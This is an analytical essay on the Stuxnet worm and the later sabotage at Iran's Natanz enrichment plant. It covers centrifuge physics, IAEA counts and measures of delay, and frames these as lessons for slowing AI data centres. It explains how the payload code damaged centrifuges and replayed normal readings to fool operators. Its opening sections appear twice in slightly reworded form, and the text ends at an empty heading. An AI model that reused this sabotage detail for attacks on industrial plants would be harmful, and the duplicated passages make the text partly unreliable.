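# Stuxnet and the Natanz sabotage: how much delay they caused, and what that implies for AI compute

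## Uranium enrichment at Natanz and three ways to measure delay

Natanz, in central Iran, was for about two decades the country's main site for enriching uranium, the step that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken much further, into the material for a nuclear weapon. Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. Several governments doubted it, and between 2009 and 2021 saboteurs hit Natanz three times: with a computer worm called Stuxnet, with an explosion in a hall where workers put centrifuges together, and with a blackout. (Israel and the United States bombed the site openly in June 2025, and more strikes followed in March 2026.)

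Covert sabotage seldom leaves much public evidence, but at Natanz, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted centrifuges before and after each attack. Their counts make it possible to estimate how long the attacks delayed Iran. The answer is also relevant to other expensive, concentrated plants that a rival might want to slow, above all the data centres that train AI models.

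### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Power reactors run on uranium with up to 5% U-235, and analysts usually define weapon-grade uranium as 90% U-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by weight.

A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube, the rotor, that spins at very high speed. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gas. The spin presses the heavier molecules against the wall slightly harder than the lighter ones, and a circulation along the tube then carries the lighter isotope, U-235, to the top and the heavier one, U-238, to the bottom. Each machine enriches the gas only a little. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, estimate that the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in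 the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste. Each machine also processes only a small amount of gas, on the order of milligrams a second.

Operators connect many centrifuges into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to raise the flow. At Natanz in 2010, a cascade held 164 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, and 18 cascades made up a module of 2,952 machines. The plant produced low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is uranium with less than 20% U-235, and most of it was around 3.5%.

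Engineers compare plants with different machines by counting separative work units (SWU). Separative work equals P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, f, p and w are their U-235 fractions, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). Making one kilogram of 3.5% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 4.3 SWU. An IR-1 produces roughly 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), so one machine would take more than five years to make that kilogram. A full cascade would make about 30 kilograms a year.

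The later IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges each deliver about 4 to 5 SWU a year by the same account. Losing one reduces enrichment capacity as much as losing five or six IR-1s, so a count of broken machines can misstate the lost capacity when a plant runs several models.

### The site

Most of the centrifuges were underground, in the Fuel Enrichment Plant. *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes three underground buildings, two of them designed to hold 50,000 centrifuges. Iran never came near that number. Before the Stuxnet losses, the number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009.

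The Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant was above ground and had room for six cascades. Iran tested new centrifuge models there and later made its more highly enriched material. Workers assembled centrifuges in other surface buildings. Damage underground reduces enrichment immediately, whereas damage to an assembly hall does not affect enrichment until the plant needs centrifuges that have not been built.

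### Ordinary breakage

IR-1 centrifuges break even without sabotage. The model is a copy of a Pakistani centrifuge, itself based on early Dutch designs, and its rotor consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. Long rotors have natural bending frequencies and must not spin at them for long. If the gas condenses on the wall, the rotor goes out of balance and crashes. The shock wave from a crash can destroy other machines in the cascade, so each IR-1 has a vibration sensor that can trigger the control system to isolate that machine.

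Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the IAEA who said that centrifuge failures can amount to 10% a year. One of these officials said that Iran often ran the machines about 5% below their nominal speed, and an official from another government said this was meant to reduce breakage.

The 10% figure comes from unnamed officials, but later inspection data roughly support it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), its quarterly report for that September, records that Iran had taken 104 IR-1s out of storage to replace damaged or failed ones, with 5,060 in use underground. That is about 8% a year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), issued that February, lists 97 more over a little more than three months, or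 about 7% a year. These were old machines in a settled arrangement, so I would expect a lower rate than in 2009, when Iran was still adding cascades.

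## Uranium enrichment at Natanz and three ways to measure delay

Natanz, in central Iran, was for about two decades the country's main site for enriching uranium, the step that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken much further, into the material for a nuclear weapon. Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. Several governments doubted it, and between 2009 and 2021 saboteurs hit Natanz three times: with a computer worm called Stuxnet, with an explosion in a hall where workers put centrifuges together, and with a blackout. (Israel and the United States bombed the site openly in June 2025, and more strikes followed in March 2026.)

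Covert sabotage seldom leaves much public evidence, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted the centrifuges at Natanz before and after each attack. Their counts make it possible to estimate how long the attacks delayed Iran. The answer is also relevant to other expensive, concentrated plants that a rival might want to slow, above all the data centres that train AI models.

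### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by weight. Power reactors use uranium with up to 5% U-235, and analysts usually define weapon-grade uranium as 90% U-235.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at very high speed in a hollow tube called the rotor. The spin presses the heavier molecules against the wall slightly harder than the lighter ones, and a circulation along the tube then carries the lighter isotope to the top and the heavier to the bottom. Each machine enriches the gas only a little. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio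 in the waste. Each machine also processes little gas, on the order of milligrams a second.

So operators connect many machines into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to raise the flow. At Natanz in 2010, a cascade held 164 IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, and 18 cascades made up a module of 2,952 machines. The plant produced low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% U-235, and most of it was around 3.5%.

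Engineers compare plants with different machines by counting separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU is P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, f, p and w are their U-235 fractions, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). Making one kilogram of 3.5% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 4.3 SWU. An IR-1 delivers roughly 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), so one machine would need more than five years to make that kilogram. A full cascade would make about 30 kilograms a year.

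The later IR-2m and IR-4 each deliver about 4 to 5 SWU a year by the same account. Losing one of them removes as much enrichment capacity as losing five or six IR-1s, so a count of broken machines can misstate the lost capacity when a plant runs several models.

### The site

Most of the centrifuges were underground, in the Fuel Enrichment Plant. *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes three underground buildings, two of them designed to hold 50,000 centrifuges. According to public counts, Iran never filled much more than a third of that space. It had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, the peak before the Stuxnet losses.

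The Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant stood above ground and had room for six cascades. Iran tested new centrifuge models there and later used it to make its more highly enriched material. Workers assembled centrifuges in other surface buildings. Damage underground reduces enrichment immediately, while damage to an assembly hall reduces it only once the plant needs centrifuges that haven't been built yet.

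### Ordinary breakage

IR-1 centrifuges break even without sabotage. The IR-1 is a copy of a Pakistani centrifuge based on early Dutch designs. Its rotor consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. If the gas inside condenses on the wall, the rotor goes out of balance and crashes. The shock wave can destroy other machines in the cascade, so each IR-1 has a vibration sensor that can trigger the control system to isolate it.

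*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the IAEA who said that 10% of centrifuges can fail in a year. Iran often ran the machines about 5% below their nominal speed, apparently to reduce breakage.

The 10% figure comes from unnamed officials, but later inspection data roughly support it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), its quarterly report for that September, lists 104 IR-1s taken out of storage to replace damaged or failed ones, with 5,060 in use underground. That is a replacement rate of about 8% a year. The February report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), lists 97 more over a little more than three months, or about 7% a year. By then the machines were old and their arrangement was settled, so a somewhat higher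 rate in 2009, when Iran was still adding cascades, is plausible.

At a normal loss rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges loses about 870. Any estimate of how many Stuxnet destroyed has to subtract these normal losses.

The effect of losing a centrifuge also depends on how many spares there are. In early 2011, Albright and Stricker's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* estimated that Iran could build 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s before it ran short of imported materials. About 9,000 were already in place and 2,000 had broken, which left enough material for 1,000 to 4,000 more. A decade later Iran had plenty of spares. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* records more than 18,000 IR-1s installed in late 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal put all but 5,060 of them into storage and let Iran use the stored machines as replacements.

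### What the inspectors count

The main public data on Natanz come from the IAEA director general's quarterly reports to the agency's board. Inspectors record whether each cascade is installed, under vacuum (usually spinning, but with no uranium going in), or fed with UF6, along with Iran's declared plans. In February 2021, for instance, Iran had told the IAEA about six cascades of IR-2m centrifuges for the underground plant. Two were enriching uranium, one was fully installed but not being fed, one was still being installed, and two were only planned.

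The reports also give the kilograms of enriched uranium produced and in stock. Some figures are for the mass of UF6 and others for the mass of the uranium in it. Because 300 kg of UF6 contains only 202.8 kg of uranium, mistaking UF6 mass for uranium mass overstates the uranium by almost half.

A cascade that inspectors list as fed may contain machines that aren't working. NTI's *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)* notes that the IAEA attached this caveat to its own figures in August 2012 and dropped it from November. Because the counts are snapshots taken a few months apart, they can also miss machines that Iran lost and replaced between visits. The inspectors do not report why machines broke. They also knew little about the control equipment, which is a serious gap when judging a worm that attacked controllers. Albright and colleagues learned from officials that Iran never let the IAEA see this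 equipment closely enough to identify the controllers.

The record got much worse on 23 February 2021, less than seven weeks before the blackout, when Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 deal. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment halls, but they lost access to data on stored centrifuges and the production of new parts, so nobody outside Iran could count centrifuge replacements as the IAEA had done in 2020. Inspectors could measure enriched uranium only once it had left the machines. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring* report of May 2021 gives Iran's estimate that it had produced 335.7 kg of low-enriched UF6 underground since mid-February, of which inspectors had verified 311.0 kg.

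### The three attacks

The outline below follows a timeline by USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, except where noted.

- Late 2009 to early 2010: Stuxnet, which tampered with the speed of centrifuge motors, disrupted the underground plant. Researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, and neither government has acknowledged it. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, conceded that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, as Albright and colleagues record.
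- 2 July 2020: an explosion wrecked the main hall of the centrifuge assembly centre, above ground. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that Israel had planted a bomb.
- 11 April 2021: an explosion knocked out the power supply to the underground centrifuges. Iran's foreign minister blamed Israel, as did press reports. The White House said that the United States was not involved.

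The date and place of the 2020 and 2021 damage at Natanz are known, but who caused it is uncertain. There is more uncertainty about Stuxnet, because inspectors saw centrifuges disappear over a period of months and had to infer the cause.

### Time to restore, output lost, counterfactual delay

In news reports, the claim that an attack "set the programme back" by some number of months can mean at least three things. Time to restore is how long capacity takes to return to its pre-attack level. Output lost is the production missed because of the attack, expressed in months of normal output. Counterfactual delay is how much later the programme reaches a given point than it would have without the attack.

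If a plant loses 25% of its capacity, runs that way for eight months and then recovers at once, its time to restore is eight months and its output lost is a quarter of eight months' production, or two months' worth. If the operators had planned only to run at a constant rate until they had a certain stock, they reach that stock two months late, so the counterfactual delay equals the output lost.

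Now suppose the operators had planned to expand the plant by half after month four, but repairs use up the spare machines and the technicians' time, delaying the expansion until after month twelve. If normal output is one unit a month, the original plan produces 4 units in the first four months and 12 in the next eight, for a total of 16. After the attack, the plant makes 6 units in the first eight months and 4 in the next four, for a total of 10. After month twelve, the plant makes 1.5 units a month in both cases, so with 6 fewer units the programme reaches any later stockpile level four months late. The expanded capacity arrives eight months late. Time to restore is still eight months, and output lost, measured against the rate before the attack, is still two units.

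Sabotage can also end up speeding a programme up. If the operators respond by installing better machines than they would otherwise have used, and the plant comes back after eight months at 125% of its old capacity, it makes up the missing two units in another eight months. After that, the programme is ahead of where it would have been without the sabotage.

The measures of delay give different results for the July 2020 explosion. The damaged hall assembled centrifuges but did not enrich uranium. The IAEA verified that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile grew by 533.8 kg in the quarter that included the explosion, so the output lost in the short run was close to zero. Any counterfactual delay depends on how many advanced centrifuges the hall would have produced in the following years.

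Inspectors' counts of installed and fed cascades give a fair idea of time to restore, and production figures help estimate output lost. Estimating counterfactual delay requires guessing what Iran would have done without the sabotage. Iran's declared plans help somewhat, but in 2009 it announced ten new enrichment plants and never built anything close to that number.

### Breakout time

Politicians mostly talk about a fourth quantity, breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. It does not include the time to build the weapon. Breakout time matters to diplomats because a centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel can quickly switch to making weapon-grade uranium. Wood and colleagues warn that this switch could happen faster than any political response. A long breakout time gives inspectors time to notice and governments time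 to act.

Breakout time depends on both enrichment capacity and the stock of uranium already enriched, since a larger or more highly enriched stock leaves less work to do. In November 2019 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2019) reported that breakout time had fallen from 8–12 months to 6–10 months. The fall reflects both a rise in capacity from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year and growth in Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 550 kg, measured as UF6.

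Breakout time is a poor measure of sabotage because it depends on the stock of enriched uranium as well as the plant's capacity. A plant that loses a quarter of its capacity needs a third longer for the same work, so a breakout time of six months becomes eight. But the damaged plant keeps adding to the stock, and by the time it is repaired, breakout time may be shorter than before the attack. According to USIP, breakout time was at least a year in 2016 and two or three months when President Biden took office in January 2021, half a year after the explosion in the assembly hall. Most of that drop came from Iran breaching the limits of the 2015 deal after the United States had left it.

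Estimates also depend on assumptions about how well the machines run. The Washington Institute, a think tank, cites analysts who found that the US put an IR-1's output at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran put it at 0.66. At those rates, the 5,060 machines the deal allowed would produce between about 3,300 and 5,060 SWU a year. FDD's starting figure of 4,554 is exactly 5,060 times 0.9, so it looks like the number of machines multiplied by an assumed output. Estimates for the same plant also differed in early 2011, when the US government put breakout at about a year, while the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group, thought that Iran could do it in six months with preparation and somewhat better-running machines.

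## What the Stuxnet code shows about the damage intended

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet got in on infected USB sticks and laptops, which contractors probably carried in without knowing. Its payload, the part that did the damage, ran on industrial controllers, which are small computers that operate a plant's valves and motors. Security researchers later analyzed copies of the code, so what the attackers were trying to do to the centrifuges is fairly well known, but how much of it happened is much less clear.

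Stuxnet's earlier payload closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and its later one changed the speed of the rotors. Someone submitted a copy of the valve version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec. Nobody understood it at the time. The speed version dates from June 2009 and still contained the valve code, but in a form that could not run.

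Both versions checked for specific equipment before attacking. The valve code looked for cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, labelled the way Iran labelled its modules. The speed code looked for motors running at 807 to 1,210 Hz (here, revolutions per second) and later returned them to 1,064 Hz. An official had told Albright and colleagues that this was the IR-1's nominal speed. The target was almost certainly Natanz.

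### Closing the valves

Each IR-1 had three fast valves, on its feed, product and waste pipes. The plant's protection system shut all three to isolate a failing machine, so technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant who has analysed Stuxnet since 2010, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran could not have kept enriching without this system, because its machines broke so often.

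The valve payload shut these valves on healthy machines. It started only after the plant had run steadily for a while, which could take about 30 days. It then closed off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of six of a module's 18 cascades. The 24 machines of the feed stage, where fresh gas enters, stayed open. Gas kept arriving there with far fewer machines to flow into, so the pressure rose. The attack ended when the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal level, or after about two hours if it had not.

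The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) estimates the damage. Normal pressure at the rotor wall is perhaps 20 to 30 torr (an atmosphere is 760), and the gas turns solid at about 130. The attack would stop at five times normal pressure, or 100 to 150 torr, which is about where the gas starts to condense and rotors crash. Up to 30 machines in a cascade (18%) could break if the feed stage survived, and up to 54 (a third) if it didn't. Across six cascades that is at most 324 machines, or 11% of a module, about as many as the module would lose to ordinary breakage in a year.

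The pressure cut-off looks deliberate. Langner points out that the attackers could have wrecked the cascades by letting the pressure rise until hundreds of machines crashed together, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The limit of six cascades is weaker evidence of restraint because, by Langner's account, one controller ran the valves of at most six.

Analysts disagree about some of the hardware. McDonald and colleagues took one group of valves to be shut-offs between stages, while Langner, working from footage of a control-room screen, concluded that the first fifteen of them release excess pressure. Both were reading essentially the same code, which identifies devices by label, so they had to work out from other evidence what each label stood for.

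Nobody outside Iran knows whether the valve attack broke anything. The institute found one possible trace of it in the plant's early days, when up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed, close to the 18% it had estimated for a cascade under attack. But it noted that incompetent operation could explain the same figure.

### Changing the rotor speed

Frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies, set the speed of the centrifuge motors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes the cycle of new settings that the 2009 payload sent them. The payload recorded normal operation for about 13 days, then set the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes before normal running resumed. About 27 days later it set the frequency to 2 Hz for 50 minutes, then returned it to 1,064 Hz. After another 27 days the cycle began again. A cascade attacked for a whole year would have run abnormally for only about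 seven and a half hours.

An IR-1 rotor would probably fly apart at 1,410 Hz, because its wall would be moving at 443 metres a second and the aluminium can withstand about 440 to 450. But Albright and colleagues calculated that the rotors may never have reached that speed. The payload set the converters to speed up by 0.3525 Hz per second, which adds 317 Hz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,007 Hz, the reduced speed that Iran often used, would reach 1,324 Hz, and one starting at the nominal 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz. If the acceleration was gentler at the beginning and end, the top speed would be somewhat lower.

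These speeds are still very dangerous, because the stress in a spinning wall grows with the square of its speed. The stress would be roughly 85 to 97% of what breaks the rotor, compared with 50 to 60% in normal running. Albright and colleagues add that the rotor might cross a speed at which it resonates, which would break it even if the stress from spinning did not.

The slow phase exploited a different weakness. An IR-1's rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds, some of them below its normal operating speed, and it can break each time it passes through one. Langner thinks the rotors nearly stopped and then ran back up, crossing these speeds twice. Albright and colleagues think the rotors may have slowed by less than 200 Hz in the 50 minutes, in which case they would have avoided much of this vibration.

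A rotor that slows down with gas inside can also go out of balance. However, *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010) reports that Symantec found nothing in the code to stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges in an emergency.

### What the operators saw

Both payloads hid the attack from the control room. The valve version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. According to Symantec, the speed version also recorded normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says it instead suspended the plant's own control program, so the displayed values stayed at the last normal reading.

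An operator would have seen a steady, normal speed either way. But Langner considered the disguise crude, because experienced engineers would sooner or later have noticed a control program that froze for up to an hour, and anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 machines slow down.

The attackers gave up some concealment when they switched payloads. Researchers found the speed version about a year after its creation, partly because it spread much more aggressively, whereas the copy of the valve version went unrecognised for more than five years. The code is consistent with several explanations for the change. McDonald and colleagues infer from the switch that the valve attack had not fully met its creators' goals, and the institute concludes that they wanted to break more machines than the valve attack could. Langner suspects that new people took over who cared less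 about being discovered and more about trying out a new kind of weapon.

### From intent to effect

The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended and of the limits they built in, but it can't show that either payload ever ran at Natanz. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that the speed payload required, and the IAEA did not know either. Langner notes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that a change in the cascade layout would have made the valve payload useless.

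The code also doesn't show how many machines broke, which depended on the condition of the rotors and whether other safety systems intervened. Langner (2010) expected that Stuxnet had by then damaged many more centrifuges than the roughly 1,000 Iran had removed, and looked to the next IAEA inspection to settle the matter. The inspection data also leave room for doubt. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

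### Slow wear or mass destruction

Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon". He argues that the attackers could have destroyed the plant's running centrifuges but chose to shorten the machines' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. As evidence, he cites the pressure cut-off and the fact that the speed payload left the protection system working, although the payload's creators already had the means to disable that system.

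The evidence that the attackers wanted only gradual wear is stronger for the valve payload than for the speed payload. The speed payload's target of 1,410 Hz, right at the rotor's limit, is an odd choice for that purpose, and the institute believes that the speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit. But Albright and colleagues observe that if the speed-up was meant to destroy as many machines as possible, few would have been left for the slow phase a month later to damage. Alternating fast and slow phases looks more like a plan for disruption.

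Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, and argues that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it longer. Iran could make IR-1 centrifuges faster than they crashed. In the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 running and, by Langner's count, another 5,000 in stock. It also seemed to be in no hurry to build up enriched uranium. Langner adds that Pakistan still got the bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. That shows a programme can survive such a loss, but not how long it takes to recover.

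If Stuxnet delayed Iran by much less than two years, and a total loss would have delayed it by about two, then the attackers gave up a lot of potential delay by holding back.

### Whether Iran had enough spares

Losing all its running centrifuges would have delayed Iran by two years or less only if it had nearly as many spares. Those spares would have had to be complete, working and safe from the same attack, and Iran would have had to get them running within two years.

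Most of the 5,000 were probably machines already standing in the underground halls, not spares in a warehouse. According to IAEA data tabulated by Albright and colleagues, 23 cascades with 3,772 centrifuges were enriching in late August 2010, and about 31 cascades with 5,084 centrifuges were not. These totals almost exactly match Langner's two numbers.

Neither payload could break a centrifuge that was not spinning, so module A28 would have been safe. Iran had installed 18 cascades (2,952 machines) there but had put none under vacuum. Twelve of the other idle cascades were in A26, the module with the heavy losses, and six of those were under vacuum and so probably spinning. With the machines in A28 alone, Iran could have replaced about 78% of its running machines.

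It is harder to tell whether the A28 machines worked. Iran had installed 14 or 15 cascades of them by August 2009 and still hadn't started any a year later. Perhaps it was in no rush, as Langner thinks, but the inspectors' counts would be the same if machines were faulty or equipment was missing. Iran certainly had some spares. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a news digest, describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones, though replacing a total loss would have required thousands.

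Iran's earlier pace gives a rough check on the two years. Iran was installing module A26 by early 2008, and by June 2009 it had 12 of the module's 18 cascades enriching and the other six under vacuum, a pace of about one cascade a month. At that rate, 23 cascades would take about two years, or less if most of the machines were already in place.

After that, Iran would have been short of centrifuges. Albright and Stricker estimated in early 2011 that it had materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more IR-1s. Later that year the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) reported that a shortage of the special steel for the rotor's bellows was "sharply limiting" production. This is hard to reconcile with Langner's remark that supply was not a problem.

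Adding those 1,000 to 4,000 machines to the idle 5,084 gives about 6,000 to 9,000, before ordinary breakage. That would be enough to restore the output of 2010, so restoring it could well have taken two years or less. But Iran would have used up the machines it needed for expansion, so it could have reached 9,000 working centrifuges much later than it would have without the sabotage. I think Langner is probably right about the plant as it was in 2010 and probably wrong about the larger plant that Iran was building.

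Stuxnet wore centrifuges out slowly. At 1,000 a year, it would have taken almost four years to break as many as Iran was running in August 2010, but researchers exposed it after one year.

### Choice or constraint

If the attackers could have done far more damage and chose not to, the modest damage at Natanz is a poor guide to what the next such attack might do. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations fall short of expectations because speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. He later added secrecy. Jason Healey objects that states have not been willing to play for higher stakes, and that the effects of repeated operations can add up, as Aanonsen (2025) recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*.

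Stuxnet provides evidence for both sides. It was slow and expensive to build, and Langner concludes that its creators must have tested it on a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas. The valve attack could wait weeks for the right conditions, and the more violent version was discovered sooner. But nothing technical forced the attackers to stop at five times normal pressure or to leave the protection system running in 2009. They could have done more damage by accepting a greater risk of exposure.

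Exposure, though, would have let Iran clean its controllers and install its spares safely. While the attack stayed hidden, replacement machines went into the same infected cascades and could break too.

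## What inspectors' counts show about Stuxnet's effect

According to IAEA inspectors' counts, the number of cascades Iran was feeding at Natanz fell by almost a quarter between May 2009 and August 2010, while monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose by about half. Much of the disagreement about Stuxnet's effect comes from analysts starting with different numbers.

### Cascades in use

In mid-2009 Iran was running two modules of 18 cascades each, A24 and the newer A26, and filling a third, A28. The table shows how many cascades Iran was feeding on each reporting date, and how many in A26 were under vacuum (usually spinning empty). The August 2009 row comes from a table by Albright and colleagues. The other figures come from the IAEA's June 2009 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, and the quarterly reports that followed.

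| Date | A24, fed | A26, fed | Total fed | A26, under vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 7 |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 November 2010 | not given | not given | 29 | not given |
| 20 February 2011 | not given | not given | 31 | not given |

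Iran stopped feeding six of the A26 cascades between May and November 2009 but kept them under vacuum. By the end of January 2010 it had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, apparently 11 of the 12 that had been running empty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), its February report, mentions only "a number of centrifuges" in those cascades. The 11 cascades held 1,804 machines when full, so Iran can have disconnected at most that many. Albright and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 broke and had to be replaced.

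So most of the losses seem to have been in cascades that were no longer producing anything by early November. If the machines broke while empty, the valve attack, which worked by raising gas pressure, could not have been the cause, but the speed attack could. The machines may instead have broken earlier, while Iran was still feeding them gas, and workers may only have cleared them out in the winter.

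The total number of installed centrifuges hardly changed. The IAEA counted 8,692 in November 2009 and 8,528 in its May 2010 report. The second figure is exactly 52 cascades of 164, so the inspectors were evidently counting the A26 cascades as full even where machines were disconnected. Albright and Walrond (2010), in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, left out the 11 damaged cascades and counted 6,724 centrifuges in use or ready to use at the end of January.

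Seven cascades in A28 were under vacuum at the end of May 2009, but none was by 12 August. The speed payload dates from June, so if it caused this, it must have reached Natanz and taken effect within about ten weeks. Iran may equally have decided to hold A28 back for other reasons.

At the normal breakage rate of about 10% a year, about 150 of the 5,904 centrifuges spinning in early November would have broken in three months anyway. If all 1,000 failed in that time, something other than ordinary breakage destroyed about 850. If the failures began at the end of May, ordinary breakage accounts for about 400 and something else destroyed about 600.

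Recovery was slow by this measure, taking between 17 and 21 months from May 2009. Iran was feeding 29 cascades on 5 November 2010 and, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), 31 on 20 February 2011.

### The halt of November 2010

In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment in the underground plant. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), which reproduces that month's IAEA report, says that Iran was feeding no cascades on 16 November and told the agency on 22 November that it was feeding 28. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, estimate that the halt lasted up to a week, and a senior US official confirmed the halt to them.

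Iran gave no reason for the halt. The worm may have damaged something, or Iran may have stopped the plant to clean its controllers, since researchers had exposed Stuxnet five months earlier. A week's output that autumn was about 30 kg of LEU, so the halt itself reduced output only slightly.

### Output

Iran estimates how much LEU it has made, and inspectors check the total about once a year by measuring the material in the plant. Dividing the reported amounts by the number of days gives the monthly rates below, in kilograms of low-enriched UF6. The last column shows the enrichment work of the average centrifuge being fed, as calculated in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011). The ranges are mostly due to changes in the number of machines during a period.

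| Period | LEU made (kg) | Kg a month | SWU a year per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2008 to 31 May 2009 | 500 | 78 | 0.5–0.6 |
| 1 June to 30 Oct 2009 | 424 | 85 | 0.5–0.6 |
| 23 Nov 2009 to 29 Jan 2010 | 257 | 115 | 0.9 |
| 30 Jan to 1 May 2010 | 362 | 120 | 0.9 |
| 2 May to 6 Aug 2010 | 376 | 118 | 0.9 |
| 7 Aug to 31 Oct 2010 | 380 | 135 | 0.8–1.0 |
| 18 Oct 2010 to 5 Feb 2011 | 471 | 129 | 0.8 |

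(The last two periods overlap by two weeks, and the last one includes the November halt.)

Output jumped in the same winter that Iran was removing broken centrifuges from A26. There was some reason to doubt the jump at first, because Iran estimated that it had made 257 kg by the end of January, but inspectors had seen only 159 kg reach the product cylinders. The gas passes through cold traps, which freeze it, on its way to the cylinders. Albright and Walrond thought the difference had probably collected in these traps after Iran emptied them for the annual inventory, though they considered the amount somewhat large.

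At the next inventory, in October 2010, inspectors verified that the plant had made 3,135 kg since it opened, 1,327 kg more than it had by November 2009. That is 123 kg a month, so the increase was real.

Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, reports a rise from about 55 to 80 kg a month, but he counts only the mass of the uranium. His numbers match the ones above when converted to the mass of UF6.

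### Two calculations of the output lost

Jones, an analyst who thought stories about Stuxnet's success were wishful thinking, estimated the loss in two ways. Jones first assumed that output is proportional to the number of cascades, so a 20 to 23% fall in that number for about 18 months would equal about four months of lost production.

This is a little high because the number of cascades was not at its lowest the whole time. If the count moved steadily between the dates in the first table, Iran was short an average of five cascades out of 30 for 17 months, which is about three months of output at the May 2009 rate.

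The second calculation uses the amount of uranium produced, and by that measure Iran lost nothing. It made 1,844 kg of LEU between the start of June 2009 and the end of October 2010. At the earlier rate of 78 kg a month, it would have made about 1,330 kg. The extra 500 kg or so is more than six months of production at the old rate.

Albright, Stricker and Walrond point out that monthly averages can hide short interruptions. But only a long interruption would matter here, and the totals show no sign of one.

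### How fewer cascades made more uranium

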